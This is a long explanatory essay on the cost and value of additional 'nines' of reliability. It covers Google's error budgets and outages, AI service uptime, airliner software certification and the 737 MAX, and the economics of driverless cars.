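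Google gives one real cost comparison, for Bigtable, its large-scale storage system. Some teams need fast, highly reliable responses from Bigtable, while others run slow bulk analyses and can tolerate more failures. Google built separate clusters of machines for the two groups, and the bulk clusters can cost as little as 10–50% as much as the others, a factor of two to ten for speed and reliability together. This doesn't give a cost per nine without knowing how many nines separate the two kinds of cluster, but the difference doesn't look close to a factor of 100.

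The time it takes to repair a fault is a better reason to expect a steep rise. Treynor and colleagues give the example of a service with a 99.99% target, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. It relies on five other services with 99.999% each, and their failures use up 26 of those minutes. The other 27 have to cover four outages of its own, one complete and three that each affect a fifth of the service. These equal 1.6 complete outages, so the engineers have about 17 minutes for each: two for the monitoring system to raise an alarm, five for someone to respond and ten to fix the problem.

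If the target and all five dependencies each gain a nine and the same four outages still happen, each outage can last only about 100 seconds, which is less time than the alarm takes. The service would have to repair itself automatically, fail much less often or confine each failure to a smaller share of users. The five services it depends on would also have to improve. This explains why the fifth nine might cost far more than the fourth, but it doesn't show that it would cost 100 times as much, or that the cost rises by the same factor with every nine.

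### Two reasons to stop

Google's first reason for not adding more nines is that users can't distinguish very rare failures of a service from failures of their own internet connection. It has measured the typical error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. Over a connection that fails 1% of the time, a user of a 99.99% available service sees about 1.01% of requests fail. Raising availability to 99.999% reduces that to 1.001%, a change nobody would notice. Over a connection that fails 0.01% of the time, the same improvement nearly halves the failures, from 0.02% to 0.011%. The level of availability at which users stop noticing improvements therefore varies by two nines, depending on the user's connection.

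This argument is about what users notice, but the provider can lose money on failures that nobody notices. Even over the worst of those connections, the fifth nine prevents 99% as many failed requests as it would over a perfect one. If each request brings in revenue, that nine is worth about $8.9 million to the $100 billion service. The argument works best when failures matter mainly because they annoy people. Treynor and colleagues make an exception for antilock brakes and pacemakers.

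The second reason is that reliability work takes engineers away from other work. *Available . . . or not?* (Ross, Brown and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary website that searches Shakespeare's plays. The site receives 100 queries a second and earns one cent for each one that succeeds. Only 80% of queries succeed within five seconds, 18% are too slow, and the rest time out or return errors. Even so, the site earns $25.2 million a year, just above its target of $25 million.

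An engineer could spend six months cutting the slow queries to 0.5%, which would add about $5.5 million a year if slow queries earn nothing. A better search algorithm might instead bring in 20% more traffic, worth about $5.0 million at the existing success rate. The reliability work is worth slightly more on these figures, but if just one in ten users with a slow query waits for the answer, the new algorithm is worth more. Ross and colleagues don't take the comparison this far, but it shows how easily the better choice can depend on a number that few teams know.

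### Spending an error budget

Comparing every feature with every reliability project would be impractical, so Google uses an error budget, which is the amount of failure that a service may have in a period. The budget is 100% minus the target:

| Target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Downtime allowed in 90 days | Failures allowed per 2.5 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 21.6 hours | 25,000 |
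| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2,500 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 13 minutes | 250 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 78 seconds | 25 |

The product managers set a target for the quarter. A monitoring system measures how the service performs, and the difference between the two is the budget that remains. If the target is 99.999% and a fault causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail, the fault uses up a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains. Once it runs out, they release only urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the excess failures. Normal releases resume when the quarter ends or, under a rolling budget, when old failures drop out of the count.

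The rule settles a standing conflict over how often to release. Google judges its developers largely on how fast they ship features and its reliability engineers on how seldom the service fails. Sharing a budget gives developers their own reason to test more carefully when little of it is left. Failures the team didn't cause, such as network outages, also use up the budget. The rule works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

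An error budget also shows how many releases a team gives up for each additional nine. Suppose one release in twenty takes the service down for twenty minutes, so each release causes an average of one minute of downtime. If nothing else fails, a 99.9% target allows about 130 releases a quarter, a 99.99% target allows 13, and a 99.999% target allows one. To add a nine without releasing less often, the team has to cut the average downtime per release by a factor of ten.

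But the budget doesn't show that the target is right. Google says a team struggling to launch features may choose to loosen its target. That is reasonable if the benefit of the features outweighs the harm from the extra failures, but someone still has to judge whether it does.

### Planned outages

Extra reliability can also make failures worse. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter in the handbook, gives the example of Chubby, a lock service that coordinates access to shared resources among programs on many machines. The global version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began building services that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, and many of the outages were visible to users.

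Google's engineers now keep Chubby from exceeding its availability target by much. If real failures in a quarter haven't pushed availability below the target, they take Chubby down on purpose. Teams that depend on it too heavily then find out soon after adding the dependency, rather than years later.

Each Chubby outage was doing more damage because outages were so rare. If outages become ten times rarer while ten times as many services rely on Chubby completely, the extra nine does not reduce the total damage. Planned outages give up some availability to limit the damage each outage does. This only makes sense because a short outage is survivable and other teams can fix their services afterwards.

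Google also advises teams to set a stricter internal target than the one they publish, so they can deal with problems before customers see them. The two pieces of advice are in some tension, because customers who always get 99.99% availability will build systems that depend on it, even if the contract only promises 99.9%.

### Failures that count alike

An availability figure doesn't reflect how harmful each failure is. Google describes two faults in an application that stores people's contacts. In one, profile pictures sometimes fail to load, and in the other, the application shows one user's private contacts to another. Both faults might produce the same number of errors, and the leak might not register as an error at all if the server returned the page normally. Google would fix the pictures quickly, but it considers it appropriate to take the whole service down for the leak. This would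 make every request fail, the worst possible result for availability, to prevent a few much more harmful failures.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, write that error budgets worked well for simple web services that store little data, but that privacy breaches and data loss now call for "error budgets of zero". Taken literally, that means infinitely many nines, which nobody can achieve. In practice, they propose looking for dangerous states of the whole system before anything has failed. In 2021, for example, a Google program that trims unused computing quotas received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service. The program scheduled a quota cut and held it for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone, and the cut caused a major outage.

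They say that a few engineer-weeks of analysis per system have uncovered hundreds of scenarios that could cause trouble. If so, even Google can still improve reliability with little engineering time, though they don't say how many of these scenarios would have led to serious outages. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* to the approach.

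The figure also leaves out timing. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) compares a service that works badly for ten seconds every hour with one that works badly for six hours once a quarter. Both add up to six hours of bad service in 90 days, or 99.72% availability. The first is a nuisance, because users can retry, while the second disrupts most of a working day. Counting requests distorts the figure further. The most active users of Google's office software send 1,000 times as many requests as the least active, so they count 1,000 times as much. People also stop sending requests when a service is down, which makes the outage look smaller.

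Ross and colleagues give an extreme example of that last problem. The dashboard of their imaginary Shakespeare site shows 99.7% availability on a day when every search fails. A typo in a configuration file has cut the site off from its search system. The web server has logged only 1,000 requests, instead of the usual 8.6 million or more, and has answered 997 of them without an error.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

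Three independent copies of data, each available 99.9% of the time, would in theory provide nine nines of availability, but Treynor and colleagues warn that real systems fall far short of that.

On 12 June 2025, a single fault disrupted Google's cloud services around the world. Google explained the cause in an incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes on his software blog. On 29 May, engineers had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to Google's cloud are within policy and quota. They introduced it one region at a time, the standard way to catch a fault before it spreads. But the faulty code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. When one occurred on 12 June, Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

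CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* says, citing Google's report, that the outage lasted from 10:51 a.m. to 6:18 p.m. Pacific time. The software company GitLab lists more than 40 affected Google services in its *Incident Review*. GitLab's website-hosting product went down completely because it stored its files with Google. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers other companies' websites, also had a serious outage. It blamed a failure at an outside supplier but accepted responsibility for its "chosen dependencies".

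A shared component like this limits what duplication can achieve. If an outage of this length happened once every ten years and every request failed while it lasted, downtime would average 45 minutes a year. That would cap availability at about 4.1 nines, however many copies sit behind the quota check. Duplication helps much more with local faults. Google Cloud (2026) traced a 15-hour interruption to some services at one European site in July 2026 to a three-millisecond voltage drop. Copies in other regions would not have been affected.

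Google could have prevented the 2025 outage with little extra work. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's report that the new code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a feature gradually. Google said that with a flag, it would have caught the problem in testing.

### Availability of AI services

Some of the largest AI services have far fewer nines than Google's usual target. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) publish 90-day availability figures on their status pages, Anthropic for its Claude models and OpenAI for ChatGPT and its other products. The API figures below are for the interfaces that other companies' software uses to reach the models.

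| Service | Period | Availability | Nines | Equivalent downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 1.9 | 25.5 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 2.2 | 13.8 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 2.1 | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 2.3 | 11.7 hours |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 3.0 | 1.9 hours |
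| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4.0 | 13 minutes |

The two companies' figures cover different months and may not measure the same thing. OpenAI warns that it aggregates across all customer tiers, models and types of error, so individual customers may see different availability. Its ChatGPT figure covers 12 components. If OpenAI weights them equally, a full-day outage of one component would lower the 90-day figure by only 0.09 percentage points.

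Anthropic reported incidents on ten of the thirteen days from 12 to 24 August. In many of its notes, it reported "elevated errors" on several models at once, which suggests shared causes, but it seldom gave the cause. One such incident, on 24 August, lasted almost three hours.

Low availability could be sensible for a young, fast-changing service, as Google thought it was for YouTube. But neither status page gives a target, so outsiders can't tell whether two nines is deliberate or a shortfall. These figures also don't measure how often the models' answers are right. Google's handbook says that correctness is important to track but usually isn't the reliability engineers' job, since it often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. For an AI model, though, correctness is a large part of what users mean by reliability, and a confident wrong answer can do more harm than an error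 message.

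## Airliner systems and the one-in-a-billion target

Google can take a faulty service offline for repair, but an airliner's flight controls have to keep working until the aircraft lands, so regulators ask for many more nines. Under American and European guidance, the probability of a failure that would bring an airliner down should be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, which is nine nines. No manufacturer can confirm by testing that a system meets that target before it enters service.

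### Where one in a billion came from

The one-in-a-billion target goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), recounts how the British aviation authority arrived at it. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the authority guessed that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. It therefore wanted all of Concorde's systems together to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

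Checking that total one hazard at a time was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions (states such as a complete loss of pitch control, regardless of which faults cause them). It divided the 10⁻⁷ per hour equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the same number another way. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10 million hours. With ten systems per aircraft and ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per system, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition allows about one to occur in the life of the fleet.

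Neither derivation includes a cost. Van Dantzig compared the cost of a higher dike with the losses it would prevent, whereas the British authority only wanted to keep new systems from making flying more dangerous.

The FAA now sets a limit for each level of severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
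| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | 7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 9 |

Each step up in severity requires two more nines. If each step is also 100 times as harmful, the expected loss is the same at every level, which is best when every nine costs the same. The categories are coarse, though. A failure that kills two people already counts as catastrophic, so it has the same limit as one that kills 400.

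Under the guidance, these numbers are an aid to engineering judgement. An estimate up to three times the limit for catastrophic failures can still comply, which is a margin of about half a nine. But no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA stresses that the figures are not goals for the accident rate.

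### What the target means for a large fleet

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That corresponds to about 100,000 flight hours per aircraft. The same assumption gives these results for other fleets:

| Aircraft in the fleet | Lifetime flight hours | Chance that a given condition ever occurs | Expected failures from 100 conditions |
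|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 63% | 100 |

The last column is a worst case because it assumes all 100 conditions are exactly at the limit. Even so, the fleet in Rushby's derivation is very small by modern standards. Boeing has built more than 11,000 737s of all versions. The FAA accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is not expected to occur during the life of all aircraft of the type, and a condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ would not meet that standard in a fleet of 10,000.

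The size of the fleet also affects what a tenth nine is worth. At the American value of a statistical life, a crash that kills 150 people costs $2.13 billion, not counting the aircraft. For one failure condition, going from eight nines to nine prevents an expected loss of about $19 per flight hour, or $1.9 million over the life of one aircraft before discounting. A tenth nine prevents a further loss of only $190,000 per aircraft, which could pay for a small extra part but hardly for another hydraulic system. However, the manufacturer pays for most of a design change only once, and across 1,000 aircraft the tenth nine is worth $190 million.

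### Why nobody can test for it

By the rule of three, showing nine nines per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years. Airlines worldwide made about 40 million flights in 2024, so if the average flight lasts two hours, all the world's airliners together would take almost 40 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers can partly avoid this problem for hardware by measuring how quickly individual parts wear out and combining the results. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and those mistakes are there from the start but show up only with particular inputs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, looked for a way around the testing problem and found none. They used an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance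 of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that level, the expected wait for one failure is more than a million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how much a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

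One exception is a system that receives a single input a day, which needs only about 1.3 years of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second. This exception doesn't apply to flight-control computers, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.65 while the total testing time grew by a factor of 11.7. If that relationship held, gaining each additional nine through testing would require about 80 times as much total testing time, which is close to the factor of 100 in Google's rule of thumb. This is probably because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

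They also calculated what someone with no prior opinion of the software can conclude from a failure-free record. After t hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another t hours without one. A 50% chance of running a billion hours without a failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours beforehand.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say their 1993 paper did not set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, though other writers have read it that way, often putting the limit at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use. They say faster computers now allow far more simulated testing than in 1993, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the test program can recognize a wrong answer.

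### Why a third backup may add almost nothing

Aircraft designers mostly reach nine nines by combining independent channels, such as three that each fail once in 1,000 uses.

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in the 1970s, adds common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable all the channels at once. If each channel fails with probability p, the chance that two fail together is

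βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. The pair therefore fails about once in 20,000 uses, 50 times as often as independent channels would. A third channel only changes the exponent from 2 to 3, which shrinks the second term to almost nothing but leaves the first unchanged.

| Channels | All independent | 5% of failures shared | 0.5% of failures shared |
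|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 167,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

When 5% of failures are shared (β = 5%), the third channel adds less than a hundredth of a nine. Separating the first two channels well enough to cut β to 0.5% adds 0.9 of a nine. To reach one in a billion with these channels, β would have to be below one in a million.

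United Airlines flight 232 is the best-known example of common-cause failure. On 19 July 1989, the fan disk in the DC-10's tail engine burst in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the burst to a fatigue crack that had grown from a flaw in the titanium and that United's inspectors had missed. The DC-10 needed hydraulic pressure to move its control surfaces and had three separate hydraulic systems. The burst destroyed the parts of one system that were attached to the engine, and fragments cut the lines of the other two where they passed through the tail.

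The crew had no procedure for losing all three systems because the manufacturer had thought it practically impossible. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died. A fourth hydraulic system with lines through the same part of the tail might well have failed too. The FAA afterwards required a valve that shuts off part of one system when it loses fluid, so that the rest of that system still works. In the model, the valve lowers β without adding a channel.

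The one-in-a-billion rule does not apply to a burst engine disk, which the FAA covers with separate rules on engine design. FAA guidance still lists such bursts among the outside events that engineers should consider before assuming that failures are independent.

For software, separation is harder. Several teams can write separate versions of a program, and the computer can use the majority result, but the teams may make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written by people who never talk to each other tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

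A manufacturer also cannot measure β precisely enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and 1% of those failures are shared, so joint failures happen once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would then have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability by two and a half nines.

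### Evidence from the way the software was made

In practice, regulators judge flight software largely by how the manufacturer developed it. The industry's standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, including objectives for reviews, testing and tracing every requirement to the code. It sets 69 for software whose failure would be hazardous, where the allowed failure probability is 100 times higher.

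Littlewood and Strigini thought that good practice gave far less assurance than the target required. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the chance that the eleventh will be ultra-reliable is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. Officials had some of the same doubts. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at the British aviation authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

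Rushby offers a better argument for the industry's approach. Reviews and proofs provide little information about how often a program will fail, but they can raise confidence that it contains no dangerous mistakes. The probability of a failure is then at most the probability that the program has such a mistake times the probability that it fails if it has one. British-style nuclear assessments set the first factor to 1 and rely on testing to show that the second is below 0.001. If a regulator accepted 0.1 for the first factor, testing would only need to show that the second is below 0.01. By the rule of three, that would take 300 failure-free trials instead of 3,000.

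Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply the idea to aircraft. If f is the probability that the software is free of faults and q is its chance of failing on a flight if it isn't, the chance of n flights without a failure is

f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, so someone who is 99% sure that the software is fault-free can be at least 99% sure that it will never fail, even over a billion flights.

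Nobody knows q, so the calculation uses the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction. After 1,000 test flights without a failure, with f at 99%, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 flights is at most 0.7%. Someone who started with no opinion would put it at 91%. The regulator can approve a small fleet for its first six months, use that record to support a larger fleet for the next six, and so on.

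The 99% figure is the weak point. The proposal is to estimate it by asking certifiers or by counting how many certified systems have never failed, but both methods have acknowledged weaknesses. A 99% chance of being fault-free is also not the same as nine nines. If an aircraft had 100 independent programs, each 99% likely to be fault-free, there would be a 63% chance that at least one contained a fault, which might or might not be very rare.

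Researchers have recently tried to make such claims safer. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako warns that ignoring even slight correlations between test failures can make an assessor dangerously overconfident, and derives bounds that don't require independence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako calculates the worst-case prediction across a range of starting beliefs, so an assessor doesn't have to defend just one. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues have formalized the staged approach for self-driving vehicles.

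Rushby suspected that flight software fell short of the target, with a true failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. As of 2011, no passenger aircraft had crashed because of a software error, but there had been several serious incidents. Essentially all of these failures came from mistakes in the requirements, which the programmers had implemented correctly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each flight, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high, and software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

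Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled as it approached a stall. Two sensors measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

Boeing's hazard assessment classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". That category allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe didn't apply, so the software could depend on one sensor. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their final report (2019) that relying on one sensor met all the certification requirements, but only because of incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond.

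Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and counteract it. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer (the small horizontal wing at the tail) without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result "catastrophic".

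The classification relied heavily on the crew as a safeguard. If MCAS misfires once in 100,000 hours and crews recover 99% of the time, a crash happens once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures. To reach one crash in a billion hours, crews would have to fail to recover from no more than one misfire in 10,000. Showing that in a simulator would take 30,000 trials without a crash.

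Additional nines would probably have cost little, because the aircraft already had a second sensor. In the redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020, MCAS compares the two sensors, switches off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. But Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the MAX as similar as possible to the older 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion.

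After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It gave pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

### Reliability and safety

MCAS responded to a high sensor reading as its specification required. Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-ran the 27-version experiment, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are separate properties. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, while safety is a property of the whole system, which here includes the sensors, pilots, maintenance crews and regulator. MCAS could have had nine nines of reliability and still crashed the aircraft, because its specification was dangerous.

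Reliability and safety can conflict. The redesigned MCAS switches itself off when the sensors disagree. This makes the aircraft much safer but makes MCAS less reliable, because it is available slightly less often than before.

Leveson's alternative is to list the control actions that would be dangerous in a given situation, such as pushing the nose down near the ground, and design the system to prevent them. Google's engineers borrowed this method in their search for dangerous states. The method is good at finding hazards like the one in MCAS, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are. A company that has found 200 dangerous scenarios still needs some idea of the likelihood of each one before it can decide how much to spend on preventing it.

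*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues for keeping numerical targets because manufacturers need numbers to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and those that only follow a standard may miss worthwhile improvements. Ashmore accepts that quantifying the reliability of all software won't be practical. Littlewood and Strigini add that experts who disagree about which practices make software safe can resolve the disagreement only by arguing about how often the software will fail. They also think calculating the failure rate is useful when it shows that there is little reason for confidence before an aircraft enters service.

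The MAX case partly supports them. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden it to rely on one sensor. The scale of severities worked as intended, but Boeing had put the failure in too low a category, which lowered the required reliability by four nines. After the crashes, Congress instructed the FAA to make manufacturers clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them, and the current FAA guidance follows that instruction.

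Defenders can also point to the accident record. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. At two hours per flight, that is about one per 12 million hours, roughly one nine better than the severe accident rate on which the British authority based its target. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT (2024) estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, an improvement of 1.6 nines. Deaths vary a lot from year to year because one accident can kill hundreds of people, as the crash of an Air India 787 at Ahmedabad did in June 2025, killing 260.

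It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the one-in-a-billion target. Rushby also credits thorough accident investigations, experienced companies and the slow pace of design changes. In his view, the most important recent improvement is a software-based system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, a type of accident that used to cause half of all aviation deaths. Such a system can be well worth installing with far fewer than nine nines, because when it misses a danger, the pilots are usually no worse off than without it.

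## Driverless cars and the decision to remove the human driver

Like a ground warning for pilots, self-driving software can be useful with only a few nines while a paid safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Without the driver, nobody in the car can correct the software's mistakes, so it needs many more nines. But a robotaxi is only cheaper to run than an ordinary taxi if it has no driver. The nine that makes the software safe enough to remove the driver can therefore be worth far more than the ones before it.

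### How many nines human drivers have

The US road safety regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) gives 1.19 deaths and 74 injured people per 100 million vehicle miles. The number of nines depends heavily on the unit:

| Distance driven | Chance of a death | Nines | Chance of an injury | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
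| One mile | 1 in 84 million | 7.9 | 1 in 1.4 million | 6.1 |
| A 10-mile trip | 1 in 8.4 million | 6.9 | 1 in 135,000 | 5.1 |
| A year (13,500 miles) | 1 in 6,200 | 3.8 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| A lifetime (850,000 miles) | 1 in 99 | 2.0 | About 1 in 2 | 0.3 |

The robotaxi company Waymo uses the same lifetime distance, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The risk estimates include harm to pedestrians and people in other cars. They are slightly too high because some crashes kill or injure several people at once.

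At 30 miles an hour, human driving has about 6.4 nines of safety per hour, counting deaths as failures. That is 2.6 nines fewer than is required for a single catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

Human driving is also getting safer. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, an improvement of 0.03 nines in a year. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, down from 1.05 in the first half of 2025.

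### Is every nine the same amount of work?

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described progress as a "march of nines". He said that a demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and that after that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there.

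That works out to between 20 and 30 months per nine. Karpathy didn't say what counts as a failure. If it means a 10-mile trip that ends in a fatal crash, going from one nine to the human level of 6.9 would take 10 to 15 years. Karpathy remembered a flawless demo ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. Counting from then, driverless cars would reach human-level safety between 2024 and 2029. Waymo's good safety record appeared at roughly that time, but the estimate is too loose to confirm anything. Most software failures don't kill anyone, so a demo that works 90% of the time already has more than one nine of safety against deaths.

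Waymo's launch dates don't settle the question either, because launching in a new city doesn't mean adding another nine of safety. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, the project began at Google in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. The first city took eleven years, and the next three took four more in total.

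Waymo's test reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles are more useful. They count disengagements, in which the safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. The average distance between them rose from about 1,240 miles in the 2015 report to 5,130 in 2016 and 29,900 in 2020. Waymo gained 0.6 of a nine in the first year and 0.8 over the next four. If its team stayed the same size, gaining a nine at the later rate would take about three times as much work as at the earlier rate.

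In 2021, the distance fell back to about 8,000 miles while Waymo nearly quadrupled its test driving in the state. Companies also have some discretion over which takeovers to report, and moving to harder streets can hide progress. So the reports are weak evidence against Karpathy's claim. But the claim is an experienced engineer's judgement, and he gave no figures for staff, money or failures to support it.

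### The nine that removes the driver

The value of a nine normally falls tenfold each time. With robotaxis, it jumps at the point where the driver can leave.

Suppose a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 20 miles an hour, which comes to $1.50 a mile. Deaths from ordinary driving cost about 17 cents a mile at the American value of a statistical life. Suppose also that the regulator lets the safety driver leave once the software alone is as safe as a human driver, which is 7.9 nines per mile. Until then, the safety driver catches enough mistakes to keep the risk at the human level.

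| Software's nines per mile | Driver in the car | Wages this nine saves, per mile | Deaths this nine prevents, in value per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | Yes | $0 | About $0 |
| 6.9 | Yes | $0 | About $0 |
| 7.9 | No | $1.50 | About $0 |
| 8.9 | No | $0 | $0.15 |
| 9.9 | No | $0 | $0.015 |

For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, about Waymo's current scale, the nine of safety that makes it possible to remove the driver is worth $312 million a year. The next nine is worth $32 million a year, and the one after that $3.2 million.

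The usual rule of buying nines until the next one costs more than it saves fails here, because the company saves no wages until the third nine lets it remove the driver. If each nine costs $200 million, a company that judged them one at a time would never pay for the first two, even though the saved wages would repay the $600 million cost of all three in about two years. The danger is stopping just short of the third nine. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, and gave up on the business in December 2024 with little return.

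Once a company removes the human driver, most of the benefit of further nines goes to people outside the company. The company still has one strong reason to keep improving safety, because the regulator can require human drivers again. If a bad crash would make the regulator suspend driverless operation for a year, cutting the chance of such a crash from 10% to 1% a year is worth $28 million a year in wages alone.

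### Remote assistance

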